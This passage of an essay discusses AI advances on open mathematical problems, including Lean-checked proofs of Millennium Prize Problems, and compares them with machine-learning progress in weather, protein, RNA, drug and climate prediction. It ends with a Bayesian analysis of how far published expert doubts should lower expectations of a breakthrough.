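An open problem is a precise statement that nobody has proved or disproved. Machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to take until about 2050 to match the best students in a university mathematics contest, and famous open problems are much harder than contest questions. As late as 2025, the results on research problems were modest. Mathematicians tried a Google DeepMind system, AlphaEvolve, on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it slightly improved the best known solutions to 23 and matched them on another 36. One of the mathematicians thought an expert could have obtained any one of these results in a few months.

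But in September 2026, an OpenAI model settled the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the standard equations for moving fluids can break down. It was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, is the 1859 conjecture that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. If true, it would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. On 10 August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* described a failed attempt to prove it by an unreleased version of Claude. The model did, however, raise the share of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the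 hypothesis itself as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". On 20 November, 102 days after Anthropic's post, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof made with Claude.

The magazine was describing the present rather than forecasting, and its description was fair on the available evidence. But it gave readers no hint of what would happen by the end of the year.

Mathematics has no archive of answers to its open problems, but it has an unusually good way to check proposed answers. In the language Lean, each step of a proof must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Alpöge's proof was about 17 million lines long. Within a day, Lean's developers and users had checked it in the four ways that *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes. They confirmed that the formal statement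 matches the Riemann Hypothesis as mathematicians understand it, that the code runs, that it proves that statement rather than another, and that it doesn't exploit a bug in the kernel.

The proof came to more than 250,000 pages when written out for human readers, and the checks do not show why it works. Anyone who doubted that AI would soon help people *understand* the Riemann hypothesis could still be right.

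Alpöge did more than type in a question. According to Torres, Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine contrasts the months of expert-guided work on this proof with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

Some doubts about mathematics still stand. A reader of the blog Computational Complexity (2026) quoted a recent post there: "I don't expect P vs NP to be solved anytime soon." The problem is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. It is still open, but the post sets no date for "soon", so nobody can say when the expectation will have come true.

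### Four possible lessons

Writers could draw several general lessons from the successes in weather forecasting and protein structure prediction. The table lists the resources each of the six fields had.

| Field | Known answers to learn from | Time until a new answer gets a score | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather up to 15 days ahead | Four decades of hourly maps | Days | Learned models ahead on most average scores |
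| Shapes of single protein chains | About 170,000 structures in 2020 | Months | Largely solved |
| RNA structure | A few thousand structures, mostly of two kinds | Months | Poor without a related structure |
| Drug binding | Many for familiar proteins, few for others | Months | About half of poses good for familiar proteins; affinity weak |
| Climate decades ahead | Fewer than three separate 30-year periods | Decades | Learned copies of physical models; no direct test |
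| Open problems in mathematics | None for the problem itself | Hours or days | Two Millennium Prize Problems solved by AI; others open |

One possible lesson is that a large, uniform archive matters more than theory. This fits proteins and RNA well, as well as drug binding, where accuracy depends on how familiar the protein is. Even the AI agents of late 2026 depend on the archive. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) asked general-purpose coding agents to predict protein structures, and they did reasonably well when they could search the databases but much worse without them.

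The lesson fails for climate, where the archive is large and uniform but describes the wrong conditions. It also fails for mathematics, where a reliable checker served much of the purpose that an archive serves in other fields. A program can make thousands of attempts at a proof and discard every one that Lean rejects. Zheng's agents had no such checker, and they were barely better than chance at picking the best of their own attempts at a protein. The contrast between archives and theory is also misleading for weather, because a physical model produced the archive.

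Another lesson is that a public score draws in outsiders, who then solve the problem. CASP gave DeepMind a contest to enter. In RNA structure prediction, outsiders have joined, but they have not solved the problem. A separate contest called RNA-Puzzles had only about ten regular participants over twelve years, according to *New prediction categories in CASP15*. When it joined with CASP in 2022, 25 groups took part, and *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* counts 46 two years later. Predictions did not noticeably improve between the two rounds. A challenge on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, did not change the organisers' view of learned methods.

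Mathematics shows that outsiders can also be a burden. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) says that such proofs "appear every year and almost all are wrong". A million-dollar prize attracted these attempts but did not make them easier to check, whereas the proof assistant Lean did. For climate projections, no public score could be used to distinguish good outsiders from bad ones in time to matter. In weather forecasting, the WeatherBench benchmark came before the successes of 2022, but the winning teams mostly compared their models with operational forecasts, so it is unclear how much the benchmark helped attract them.

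In weather forecasting, a steepening trend was better evidence than an expert's timeline. In a year, Weyn and colleagues cut the gap between their network and ECMWF's model from about four days of useful forecast to two. Had the gap kept halving each year, it would have been about half a day by 2022, when learned models caught up. A reader who extended that trend in mid-2020 would have done much better than one who trusted Palmer. In protein structure prediction, AlQuraishi based his timeline on an extended trend, and progress was still faster than he predicted.

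But trends can stop. Predictions of how several proteins fit together improved enormously in the 2022 contest, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote that progress then seemed to have stalled in 2024. Flat trends can also end, as protein scores barely moved for about ten years before rising sharply. The current flat trend in RNA scores therefore supports the doubters only weakly. In mathematics, it is hard to find a trend to extend. Claude's 67.2% was a striking jump, but it did not measure how much of a proof was complete, and nobody could have used it to predict when a proof would arrive. Climate projection has no series of scores, and for drug binding, the 2024 contest was the first with companies' data.

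The last candidate lesson is that doubts about what a method cannot do now are a poor guide to what it will do in five years. This holds for weather and single protein chains, and partly for drug poses. In mathematics, a doubt was out of date within three months. But the lesson fails for climate, where Dueben and Bauer's doubt about conditions outside the record is as strong as it was eight years ago. The doubt about RNA has lasted only three years, which is too short to count for or against the lesson.

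Doubts about data do not always outlast doubts about methods. In weather forecasting, forty years of records turned out to be plenty. Whether a doubt about data lasts seems to depend on whether the doubter counted the data the way a network uses it. Palmer's figure was for matching whole maps, whereas Schneider and colleagues counted RNA by the nucleotide and also looked at how varied the examples were. Their doubt therefore has better support than Palmer's had, though a new kind of training data could still overturn it.

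### How far a doubt should lower the odds

An example with invented numbers shows how much someone can infer from knowing only that experts in a field have published doubts about machine learning there. Suppose that a breakthrough will come within five years in 200 of 1,000 scientific fields, and that experts publish doubts in 90% of the fields where no breakthrough comes and in 60% of the fields where one does.

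Doubts then appear in 720 of the 800 fields without a breakthrough and in 120 of the 200 with one. Among the 840 doubted fields, the share with a breakthrough is

120 / (120 + 720) ≈ 14%

Hearing the doubt lowers the chance of a breakthrough only from 20% to about 14%, because doubts are so common in this invented world. Silence would be more informative, since experts publish no doubts in 160 fields and 80 of those have a breakthrough, a chance of 50%.

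The result depends heavily on the two invented rates for publishing doubts. The next table keeps the 20% starting chance and changes only those rates.

| Experts publish doubts where no breakthrough comes | Experts publish doubts where one comes | Doubts that prove right | Chance of a breakthrough after hearing a doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 97% | 3% |
| 90% | 60% | 86% | 14% |
| 90% | 90% | 80% | 20% |
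| 60% | 90% | 73% | 27% |

The last two columns always add up to 100%, so asking how far to trust a doubt is the same as asking how often such doubts have been right. In the last row, the estimated chance of a breakthrough is higher after hearing a doubt. This can happen because experts have little reason to write about machine learning in their field until somebody is seriously trying it, and people may try hardest where success is near. Schneider and colleagues, for example, wrote their paper because AlphaFold had caused so much excitement about RNA.

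The weather and protein cases cannot show which row is closest to the truth. In both fields, experts doubted machine learning and the breakthrough came anyway. There are 20 such fields in the first row, 120 in the second and 180 in the other two, so a writer looking for two famous failures of doubt would find them in any row. Telling the rows apart requires knowing how many doubted fields saw no breakthrough, and those fields rarely make the news.

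To estimate how often such doubts hold up, researchers would have to collect every doubt published in, say, 2020, including those since forgotten, decide beforehand what would count as a breakthrough in each field, and check the results in 2025. The four comparison fields cannot replace such a study, because a different four could easily have given a different mix of outcomes. Among these four, the doubt has held so far in one field, has partly failed in another and cannot yet be tested in a third, while the fourth field has had major successes.

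The calculation also treats all doubts alike, as if the reader knew only that experts were sceptical. Someone who reads the experts' arguments can judge each doubt more accurately, and in 2020 could already have spotted the weakness in Palmer's claim about data.

### Questions to ask of a published doubt

Four questions help a reader judge how seriously to take a particular doubt. The 2023 RNA paper is a good test case for them because its outcome is still open.

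1. **Which target does the doubt concern?** Schneider and colleagues meant "reliable" prediction of RNA structures in three dimensions, but they didn't define reliable. A program could come to predict most natural RNAs well and still fail on those with no known relatives, and people would then argue over who had been right, much as they argued over whether AlphaFold2 had "solved" protein folding. For drugs, a doubt about poses and a doubt about affinity need separate answers.

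2. **What is the time limit?** The RNA paper has a clear one, the end of 2029. "Anytime soon" has none, so a reader has to guess how long the writer had in mind. No number of failures could have confirmed Palmer's "ever".

3. **At what scale did anyone test the method?** Dueben and Bauer, for instance, had tried only small networks. Schneider and colleagues relied partly on the 2022 contest, when learned programs for whole RNA structures were only about two years old. The 2024 contest was a better test, with nearly three times as many targets and many more entrants, and its results agreed with them. That should increase a reader's confidence in the doubt.

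4. **What result would change the author's mind?** Schneider and colleagues invited others to refute them and named the developments that might do it, but they set no score. A suitable one would be accurate irregular pairs in a blind contest, for RNAs without a related structure. Some doubts have no such answer. No score from a network trained on examples could satisfy Peter Moore and his co-authors, who wanted structures calculated from physics. That is a view about what the problem is, and a reader shouldn't count it as a forecast.

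The same questions apply to optimistic forecasts. Kryshtafovych and colleagues expected some of the coming progress by the 2026 contest, which gives their forecast a date and an independent test. But they did not say how large an improvement would count, so readers may disagree about whether they were right even after seeing the full results.
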